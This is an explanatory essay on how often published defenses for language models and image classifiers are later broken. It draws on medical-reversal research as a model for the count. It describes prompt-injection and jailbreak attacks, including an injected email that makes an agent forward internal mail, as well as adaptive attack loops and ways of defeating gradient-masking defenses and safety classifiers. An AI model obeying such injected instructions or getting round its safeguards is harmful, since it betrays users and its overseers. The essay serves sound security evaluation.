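# How often published defenses for language models are later broken or reversed

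## Defenses for language models and what it means for one to fail

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many things that their developers want to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon or leaking a user's private email. Companies and academic researchers have published many defenses against this. Some add a few lines of instructions, some retrain the model, and some put a separate program in front of it. Many came with excellent scores. Meta SecAlign, a training method from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, let through about 2% of the attacks in a fixed test. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to that defense in *The Attacker Moves Second*, 96% got through.

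Both figures are correct. The first measures how the defense does against a standard list of attacks, and the second measures how it does against someone who is trying to beat it. One example can't show how often published defenses fail this way, and asking that question requires some vocabulary.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as an attacker, gives a model to make it do something its developer has tried to prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that make a model answer a wide range of forbidden requests, because these do much more damage than one forbidden answer extracted with great effort.

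In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's intent. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. A user asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) to summarize the inbox. If the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

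A defense against one of these problems may do nothing about the other. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes an honest user and offers no protection against jailbreaks.

### Six families of defense

A literature search for *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found 41 papers on prompt-injection defenses by October 2025, and jailbreak defenses also have a large literature. The defenses fall into roughly six families.

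The easiest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model still follows it. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers. Other methods search automatically for a wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train it further on examples of good behavior and on human ratings of its answers, and some also train it on attacks. Meta SecAlign, for example, plants an instruction in a document and trains the model to answer the user's question about the document instead of obeying the planted instruction.

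Classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. They are easy to install because they leave the main model unchanged. Anthropic uses two layers in its coding agent. One inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run.

Hidden checks depend on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, and the system flags the text. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the second time. An action that appears in both runs probably came from instructions in the document the agent read.

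Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, particular knowledge. An attacker may be able to recover knowledge that the model still has but no longer shows. It is also hard to specify exactly what the model should forget, because near-identical content can appear in many places in the training data (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*).

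Finally, some designs enforce restrictions outside the model, in ordinary software. *CARI* (2026) describes several, including CaMeL and Progent. CaMeL separates the choice of actions from the data an agent reads, so text on a web page can't determine what the agent does next. Progent limits which tools the agent may use. These designs are meant to limit what the model can do if an attacker fools it.

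### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually score a defense by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks, or of attack goals, on which the attacker gets the forbidden result. The score depends heavily on whether attempts or goals are counted.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten forbidden requests. Thirty of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over six requests, and only one request succeeds on the first attempt. The attack success rate is 3% if the tester counts attempts, 10% if she counts requests that succeeded on the first attempt, and 60% if she counts requests that succeeded at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count requests rather than attempts, despite the name, so a researcher can raise the rate just by allowing more attempts.

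The arithmetic is simple when attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. After 392 attempts it is 98%. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a real case. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an older one, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack had 392 attempts per request while the older one had one.

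Real attacks don't follow the formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections got past that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap probably arises because attackers can achieve some goals in a few attempts but fail at others however often they try. A tester therefore has to measure both the per-attempt and per-goal rates, because the second can't be calculated from the first.

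In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic did so. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with the company's extra prompt-injection filters switched off. Against the model Claude Sonnet 5 it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, but in 7 of the 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 scenarios. (All of the Fable 5.1 successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request as a possible cyberattack.)

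Each response also has to be judged as a successful attack or not, and when there are thousands of responses, a program usually does this. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three small models. One method, which translates requests into less common languages, scored 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of 50 replies the researchers read from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

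Better judges can still give misleading results. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors on the second system are mostly false alarms. Rando and colleagues observe that a defense will get a perfect score by definition if it filters its output with the same model that serves as the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

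Any attack success rate should be reported with the failure rate without an attack, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does. That failure rate can be high when each request is repeated many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, and under their stricter judge none succeeded on a single try. When they collected 100 answers to each request, half of the requests succeeded at least once.

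The other figure measures how well the model still does its job, since a model can block every attack by refusing every request. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model with no defense showed 0% attack success because it was too weak an agent to hijack. It completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks.

### Fixed tests, adaptive attacks and threat models

A static test runs a defense against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat. Its weakness is that the defender may have trained on similar attacks, while a real attacker can try something else.

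An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defense under test. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. The candidates can come from a mathematical search, another language model, or a person.

Tests often fall between a fixed list of old attacks and an attacker who adapts to the defense. Many papers run a well-known automatic attack without adjusting it to the defense, which Nasr and colleagues don't accept as adaptive. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the new ones. Such an attacker is harder to withstand than an old list, but easier than one who works on the new model directly.

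Adaptive attackers also tend to make repeated attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), held 21 scenarios fixed and found success rates of 0–1% on the attacker's first turn and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds, in which the attacker saw earlier replies and adjusted its approach. But fifteen independent tries at 1% each would give about a 14% chance of at least one success, so these two results alone don't show how much the attacker gained by learning.

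Whether an attack counts against a defense at all depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and can spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Full access: the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and can calculate how a change in the input will affect the output.
- Scores only: the attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs, but can't look inside.
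- Text only: the attacker sees just the final output, as an ordinary user does.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone full access.

A successful attack was easier to define in older research on image classifiers. The attacker could change each pixel only by a tiny amount, and the attack succeeded if the label came out wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have no such natural limit, because any text might be an attack and "harmful" has no formal definition. Authors therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as a successful attack. In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, the attacker can write anything into the untrusted material but can't alter the trusted instructions. A jailbreak by the user falls outside those limits and wouldn't count against their defense, but the attack behind the 96% figure fell within them.

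The most contentious part of defining failure is how much effort to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a large amount of computing power, as is usual in security research, and don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Anthropic calls its own test "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and each further attempt raises the risk of detection. Assuming a strong attacker seems fairer for judging a claim of near-perfect protection, since others may be able to copy an attack without repeating the work of finding it. But it probably overestimates how often a product will fail in ordinary use.

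### Broken, weakened, held, untested, reversed

A re-test is a later evaluation of a published defense, usually by other people and with stronger attacks. The first four categories below depend on whether a defense was re-tested and what the result was. The fifth also depends on whether anyone was using the defense.

| Outcome | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Broken | An adaptive re-test beats the defense in at least half of cases, within the threat model it claimed |
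| Weakened | A re-test shows clearly more successful attacks than the authors claimed, but fewer than half |
| Held | The claimed protection survives an adaptive re-test, so far as that test went |
| Untested | Nobody has published an adaptive re-test |
| Reversed | People adopted the defense in practice, and it then turned out to add little or no protection, or its operator withdrew it because it failed |

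The line at one half is a convention, and which side a defense falls on can depend on what is counted. A result like the one for Fable 5.1 would fall well below the line by attempts (9.26%) and well above it by scenarios (31 of 40). A "weakened" defense may still be inadequate, because an attacker who can email a thousand inboxes doesn't need a high success rate. "Held" is always provisional because, as Nasr and colleagues stress, a test that fails to break a defense doesn't prove that nothing will.

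A broken defense may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four classifiers they tried more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. They still recommend such filters as a limited part of a larger system, because filters stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. Anthropic reports that with its prompt-injection filters on, the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, although the attacker still got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

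"Broken" and "reversed" mean different things. The second term comes from medicine, where a practice is reversed when it is already established and a better study finds it no better than what it replaced, or than doing less. A method that exists only in a research paper can't be reversed, however badly it does in a re-test, because nobody was relying on it. An adopted defense can also be broken without being reversed. Attacks got past Model Armor, a Google classifier, more than 90% of the time, so it counts as broken. It would count as reversed only if someone compared the same system with and without it and found little or no difference, or if Google withdrew it because it failed. The share of defenses broken is therefore a share of those that somebody re-tested, and the share reversed is a share of those that somebody adopted.

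## How medicine counts practices that later trials overturn

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, and Adam Cifu, an internist at the University of Chicago, introduced the term medical reversal in a 2011 research letter. Under their definition, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?*, a trial that contradicts current practice counts as a reversal only if it improves on earlier trials through a better design, more statistical power (usually more patients) or a more suitable comparison group.

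Doctors also drop treatments because something better comes along. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives the example of tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that improved on an older one, alteplase. Patients given alteplase had still received a drug that worked. UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion*, an article about Prasad and Cifu's 2015 book on reversals, describes a reversal differently: "the practice never worked. We were wrong all along." Earlier patients turn out to have had the cost and side effects of a treatment that was no better than doing less.

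These treatments usually looked sensible at the time. According to *Medical Reversals in Family Practice* (2020), doctors adopted the treatments it uses as examples because they were biologically plausible or had encouraging results in observational studies, which don't assign treatments at random.

### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

By the 1980s, hospitals were saving many more people after heart attacks. Some survivors had frequent extra heartbeats that started in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats with drugs seemed reasonable. In a 1986 pilot study, one class of drugs almost eliminated them, according to *Medical Reversals, Spins e Resultados Divergentes em Ensaios na Cardiologia*.

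The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the result that matters, which here was survival. Surrogates are popular because they are quick to measure. A portable recorder can count extra beats in a day, while comparing death rates takes hundreds of patients and many months.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) made that comparison. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 1989 they had treated 2,309 patients this way and had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%). Only those patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already worked, as measured by the surrogate, for everyone who took it in the main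 trial.

*Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

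A doctor with 20 such patients could hardly have noticed the harm, because one more death in ten months looks like bad luck among people who have already had a heart attack. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results especially surprising because the patients had been at only moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

Doctors wrongly assumed that because extra heartbeats predicted death, removing them would prevent it. The beats may have been a sign of heart damage rather than the cause of death, and a drug that suppresses them can also affect the heart in other ways. In a milder example from cancer treatment, some doctors treated tumors that had spread to the liver by delivering chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery. A review of the trials found that this method shrank more tumors than an ordinary drip did, but patients didn't live longer.

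CAST also shows that a reversal applies to particular patients. The trial tested people who had had heart attacks, and the 1989 report left open whether its results held for anyone else. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reappraisal, accepts the results for those patients but argues that doctors wrongly extended them to heart conditions the trial did not study.

### Counting reversals step by step

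A list of cases like CAST can't show how common reversals are, because people remember the dramatic ones. Prasad, Cifu and their collaborators therefore went through whole journals. Their largest count is *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019).

1. The researchers chose the three general medical journals with the highest citation scores. They read 15 years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* (2003–2017) and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2011–2017), since an earlier count had covered 2001–2010. This gave 7,036 original articles.
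2. They kept randomized trials of a medical practice, which could be a drug, an operation, a screening test or a way of organizing care. They dropped trials of purely biological questions, such as the effect of testosterone on muscle mass. That left 3,017.
3. They sorted the practices into new and established. A practice was established if guidelines recommended it or if the researchers could document its use outside trials. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices, which left 1,644.
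4. They classified each result. A trial was positive if it met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. It was negative if it missed that endpoint, or if it measured something like death or quality of life and found no statistically significant advantage over older or lesser care. Mixed results were inconclusive, and so were most trials that stopped early. There were 415 negative trials of established practices.
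5. They looked for a systematic review, a study that pools the trials on a question, to check each negative result. Reviews contradicted 19 of them, and 396 reversals remained.

Two people made each judgment independently, and a third settled the disagreements. Four physicians then went through all the reversals to confirm them.

The list goes well beyond drugs. One entry is fitness trackers for weight loss. People in a diet and exercise program lost 3.5 kg over two years with a tracker and 5.9 kg without one. Another is a machine that does chest compressions after cardiac arrest. It was meant to press more consistently than a tired paramedic, but 3.1% of patients treated with it left the hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those who had compressions by hand.

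### Why one count gives 40% and another 13%

For the earlier count, *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Cifu and others read ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice. They sorted these by whether the practice was new and whether it did better than the alternative it was tested against.

| | Better than the comparison | No better |
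|---|---|---|
| New practice | Replacement: 756 | Back to the drawing board: 165 |
| Established practice | Reaffirmation: 138 | Reversal: 146 |

Another 139 articles were inconclusive. Since 363 articles tested an established practice, the reversal rate was 146 out of 363, or 40.2%.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report a lower reversal rate of 13%, or 396 of 3,017 trials. Nearly half of the 3,017 trials tested new practices, which can't count as reversals because they hadn't yet been adopted. Including these trials lowers the rate without adding information about established treatments, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that medicine had become more reliable or that one of the counts was wrong.

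The table below gives both rates for each count. It adds a count from *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), which applied nearly the same method to trials published in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

| Count | Reversals | Share of tests of established practice | Share of all tests of a practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 40% of 363 | 11% of 1,344 |
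| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 24% of 1,644 | 13% of 3,017 |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 13% of 495 | 4% of 1,542 |

When researchers tested established cancer practices, about one in eight failed. Haslam and colleagues' figure is only 4% because they also count trials of new treatments, which make up two-thirds of their denominator. The 4% is therefore weak support for their view that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them.

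Even with the same denominator, the 2013 count's 40% is well above the 2019 count's 24%. The choice of journals probably explains some of the difference. The 2013 count used only the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where reversals made up 8.6% of original articles in the 2019 count, compared with 5.3% in *JAMA* and 4.3% in *The Lancet*. The 2013 count also wasn't limited to randomized trials.

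Qureshi (2017), in *Evidence Reversal*, reviewed the *New England Journal of Medicine* again for 2000–2016 and classified 54% of 611 randomized trials of established practice as reversals, compared with 40% in the 2013 count. Much of the difference may come from how the two counts treat unclear results. Qureshi's analysis compares reversals with reaffirmations, while the 2013 count includes 79 inconclusive articles in its denominator. Without them, the 2013 figure would be 51%.

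### Following claims forward

In all of these counts, researchers started with the later trial and checked whether it overturned an earlier practice. In 2005, before the term "medical reversal" existed, John Ioannidis instead started with the original claims and checked what happened to them. He took clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times, and looked for later studies of the same question that were larger or better controlled.

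According to the summaries by Qureshi and by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, later research contradicted 16% of the findings, found a weaker effect than the original study for another 16%, and found a similar effect for 44%. Nobody had retested the remaining 24%. Leaving those out raises the share contradicted from 16% to 21%, and the share either contradicted or weakened from 32% to 42%.

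Ruchon and colleagues applied a similar method to family medicine in 2022 and found a much lower rate. They compared the results of 408 randomized trials from the early 2000s with what a medical reference work said on each topic in 2019. Of these results, 35 (9%) had been contradicted. In 17 of those, a treatment that had seemed no better than the alternative turned out to be better. In the other 18, about 4% of all the trials, the treatment lost its support.

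The rate is low partly because editors had already selected these trials for sound methods and for outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival. Such evidence seems to last, but 9% is best read as a minimum, because Ruchon and colleagues counted a trial as "not reversed" both when later research had confirmed it and when nobody had looked again.

### Objections to the counts

*eLife* published its reviewers' criticisms of the study by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, along with the replies. In one criticism, the reviewers asked why the researchers had left the *BMJ*, which often publishes this kind of work, out of the journals they read. The researchers answered that they had agreed on three journals with their funder, and that reading those had already taken 7,000 hours and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

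The choice of journals could bias the rate in either direction. A leading journal may be more willing to publish a negative trial if it contradicts a famous positive one, which would make reversals look too common. But many negative trials are never published, which would make reversals look too rare. For example, thousands of sarcoma patients received the drug olaratumab based on one small trial. A larger trial then found no survival benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The list by Haslam and colleagues leaves this reversal out because the result hadn't yet appeared as a full journal article.

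The reviewers also suspected that the definition of "established" was too loose and that some of the 396 practices had never been widely used. The researchers called this "a fair point". Their definition covers anything from occasional to nearly universal use, and they said a proper answer would require searching billing and treatment databases for every practice. They still defended a broad definition, arguing that even an occasional practice is hard to get rid of once doctors have started it.

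A more serious problem is how the researchers decided that a treatment had failed. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How to think about medical reversals* (2019), was sympathetic to the project but worried that it relied on statistical significance. If a trial suggested a real benefit but missed the usual threshold, the method would count it as negative.

Some of the published reversals rest on weak evidence. The list includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial of about 161,000 women that found 17% fewer breast cancer deaths in the screened group, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. This doesn't show that screening fails, though a separate review of the evidence judged the chance of benefit to be small. The list also includes the sleeping pill zopiclone, based on a trial that compared 16 people on the drug with 12 on placebo. Other reversals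 have much stronger support. For example, among about 2,500 stroke patients, compression stockings made almost no difference to the rate of blood clots (10.0% with them and 10.5% without) and caused more side effects.

The researchers checked the 396 reversals against systematic reviews to catch weak verdicts. The reviews confirmed 209 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share of established practices that failed their test from 24% to just under 13%. When peer reviewers asked, the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't graded the quality of the systematic reviews or the individual trials.

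Researchers don't choose practices to test at random, and this is the most serious limit on what the rates can mean. As the reviewers wrote, "there is no point in running trials if something is already proven." Nobody runs a trial of whether to set a broken leg, for example. The practices that do get a trial are often ones that somebody already doubts, so they probably fail more often than the rest.

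Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, researchers test the 100 they doubt most, and 40 fail. The failure rate among tested practices is 40%, but the tests have shown only 4% of all practices to be useless. The true share could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, depending on the 900 that nobody tested. In response to a related criticism, Herrera-Perez and colleagues said that their work was descriptive. They aimed to list practices that doctors should give up, and such a list can be useful even if it reveals little about medicine as a whole.

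### What such a count needs

Anyone making a similar count of treatments or language model defenses has to settle five things before looking at the results.

The count needs a defined population, such as every article in certain journals over certain years, so that nobody can pick cases to suit an argument. The population also sets the denominator of the final percentage. Counts that start from original claims, unlike those that start from later trials, can show how many claims nobody re-tested.

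Each case needs a record of what people believed, for which patients, and when. For decades doctors recommended aspirin to prevent first heart attacks, but recent trials don't support this. Ruchon and colleagues attribute the change partly to a decline in smoking, which lowered the risk of heart disease until the harm from bleeding caused by aspirin outweighed its benefit. The original advice may therefore have been right when doctors gave it.

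Counting a practice as overturned requires evidence that it had been adopted. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared successive editions of the same guideline. In 129 guidelines, it found 11 cases where a medical society advised against something it had earlier recommended and offered nothing in its place. An old guideline shows that experts endorsed a practice, but not how many doctors followed the advice. Haslam and colleagues instead searched for the earliest documented use of each cancer treatment outside trials, which came a median of nine years before the trial that overturned it.

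A later trial should count as a reversal only if it is stronger than the evidence it contradicts, and anyone counting reversals should state how it is stronger. CAST was stronger than the 1986 pilot study because it measured deaths. A trial with 28 people in the relevant comparison isn't obviously stronger than earlier work, and if the two disagree, the sensible response is to run a larger trial.

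Finally, the count needs a rule for which outcome decides whether a practice was overturned, how large a difference matters, and how to treat unclear results, so that an uncertain trial doesn't count as a failure by default. People will still disagree about individual cases. Herrera-Perez and colleagues expected this and published a summary of all 396 reversals, so a reader who rejects the verdict on mammograms can remove that case and recalculate the rate.

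## The same count for defenses, tried first on image classifiers

Nobody seems to have published a count like the medical ones for language-model defenses. Some researchers have re-tested groups of defenses, but they chose the groups themselves, so the share that failed isn't a failure rate for the field. For example, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve, and *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) re-tested eight. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several catalogues of defenses that place restrictions outside the model, and finds that none includes a standardized, independent adaptive test.

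The protocol below is therefore new, adapted from the medical counts. Defenses of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, are a good place to try it because their claims are precise and other researchers have re-tested many of them. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Papers on these defenses usually state how much the attacker may change the picture and what share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly, so a re-test can check the claim directly.

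### An audit protocol

As in the medical counts, the auditor starts with a fixed list of cases, such as every defense paper one conference accepted in one year or every one a fixed search finds.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched for working defenses of image classifiers to build a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*. They started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted on a large preprint server in the past ten years. A simple text filter cut these to about 10,000, and a language model picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. Removing near-duplicates and papers without public code left 211. The team could not get the code for most of these to run after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, which left 46 papers.

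An audit of only the defenses that still run would miss nearly four-fifths of the 211, so the protocol keeps the others on the list as untested. It also needs a rule for near-duplicates, because dozens of papers propose variants of the same method and one attack would probably beat them all. Carlini and colleagues note that later work has shown over thirty published image defenses to be ineffective, but without a full list of published defenses, that count doesn't give a failure rate.

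For each defense on the list, the auditor records the following.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The authors' figure, the data they used, and the score of the same model without the defense |
| Threat model | What the authors allowed the attacker to know, change and spend |
| Date and version | When the defense appeared, and which version the re-test attacked |
| Adoption | Any documented use outside research |
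| Re-test | Who ran it, whether they used the authors' own code, and whether the authors accepted the result |
| Attacker's resources | Access, attempts, computing time and number of repeated runs |
| Result | The success rate, its unit, and the method of judging success |

Researchers can easily collect some of this if they plan for it. The software in *SoK* (2025), a framework for comparing attacks and defenses on language models, automatically logs each test's settings, number of queries, running time and date.

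Repeated runs matter because attacks involve chance, and a single run can easily miss requests that another would unlock. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports three runs of one attack on the same undefended language model, each with a different random starting point. The runs agreed only moderately on which requests got through, with an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical lists. When the judging program scored the same responses twice, the correlation was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack.

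To choose among the verdicts defined earlier, the auditor first checks whether the authors' claim survived. If it did, the defense held, no matter how modest the claim was or how often the attack succeeded. Two people should code each case separately.

### Nine defenses from one conference

The closest thing to a complete set of published defenses comes from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the nine defenses accepted there that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model and had no mathematical proof. In a talk on the work, Athalye and colleagues put the total at 13 defense papers. Of the four they excluded, two had proofs and one claimed only to resist attackers who can't see inside the model.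 The paper doesn't give a reason for the fourth.

The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier still labeled correctly under attack. In most rows the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 shades. The verdicts come from applying the protocol to the figures in the paper. The paper doesn't give the original claim for two of the defenses.

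| Defense | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy in re-test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (converts colors to a coarse scale) | 50% | 0% | Broken |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (flags pictures that look unusual to the network) | Authors' own attack never succeeded | 5% | Broken |
| Input transformations (crop, compress or rebuild the picture) | Over 60% | 0% | Broken |
| Stochastic activation pruning (randomly switches off parts of the network) | Not given | 0% | Broken |
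| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% | Broken |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a second network) | 46% | 9% | Broken |
| Defense-GAN (swaps the picture for a similar generated one) | Over 95% for the best version | 55% | Weakened |
| Adversarial training | Not given | 47% | Held |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% | Held |

Of the nine defenses tested, six were broken, one was weakened and two held. This agrees with Athalye and colleagues, who report circumventing six completely and one partially. The share broken is 67% if only the tested defenses are counted, or 46% if the four untested papers are included, for a total of 13.

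The row for local intrinsic dimensionality is doubtful. The method's creators told the re-testers that they had intended it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The attack that beat it also wasn't strictly adaptive, because it ignored the detector and produced pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Without this row, the count would be five broken out of eight.

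The verdicts describe whether a claim was reliable, not how much protection a defense gives. Adversarial training held even though it classified only 47% of pictures correctly under attack, while Defense-GAN was rated weakened with 55% correct, on much easier pictures of handwritten digits. Cascade adversarial training held because its creators had tested it properly and claimed little. It classified only 15% correctly under pixel changes half as large as in most of the table, while ordinary adversarial training gets over 70% right under changes of that size.

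### Why the original tests misled

Many of these authors had tried strong attacks on their own defenses without success. Athalye and colleagues found the same flaw in seven of the nine defenses and named it obfuscated gradients.

An attacker with full access to a classifier can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. She alters the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A defense can stop this search by making the gradient unusable, but the altered pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who searches differently can find them.

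Thermometer encoding does this by turning smooth color values into steps. The ground is flat between steps, so the gradient gives no direction. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the real defense to see what the classifier would answer, but using a smooth ramp in place of the steps when they calculated the gradient. The simplest version of the trick works on any defense that processes a picture x with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. If g changes the picture only a little, then

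gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, calculated at the point g(x)

The attacker never has to calculate a gradient through g. The approximation is slightly wrong at every step, but it is good enough over many steps.

Randomized defenses hide the gradient in another way. If a program resizes each picture by a random amount, the gradient is different every time. The creators of this defense had considered an attack that accounts for many random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, and accuracy fell from 33% to zero.

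PixelDefend passes the picture through a second network many times. A gradient calculated back through that many passes tends to shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. The smooth substitute worked here too, because PixelDefend's output is close to its input.

The original results sometimes contained signs that a defense had been tested with too weak an attack. When the thermometer defense was combined with adversarial training, its creators' own attack, which had full access to the model, left accuracy at 80%. Adversarial examples made for a different model and copied over left it at 67%. An attacker who knows more shouldn't do worse, so the full-access attack must have been missing adversarial examples that existed. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit, since it could always replace the picture with a different one.

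These tests relied on a surrogate outcome, the failure of known attacks, much as doctors relied on the suppression of irregular heartbeats before the CAST trial. This outcome often accompanies real security, but a defense can make known attacks fail without making the classifier any more secure.

### Better testing didn't end the failures

A year earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detecting altered pictures instead of labeling them correctly. Six of the ten did much worse than their creators believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. One of the six caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger standard attack it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered pictures.

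One detector looked for unusual statistical patterns in pictures of handwritten digits. It relied on a feature of those pictures that had little to do with attacks. Nearly all of them have a plain border where the pixels are exactly zero, and attacks tended to change those pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on color photographs.

When the attacker knew how the detector worked, Carlini and Wagner could fool all ten. Five detectors made no difference to how much they had to change a picture, three made a small difference, and two helped only on simple pictures. The best method, which checks whether the network's answer stays stable when parts of the network are randomly switched off, forced them to make changes about five times as large on color photographs. The changes were still invisible, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. This method counts as broken under the protocol,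 although Carlini and Wagner describe it as the only one that was "not completely broken".

Researchers responded by testing their defenses more carefully. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and beat all of them. (Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition.)

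In one case they hardly needed a new attack. The defense combined several networks trained to disagree with one another, and its creators reported 48% accuracy after a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different type of attack then reduced it to zero.

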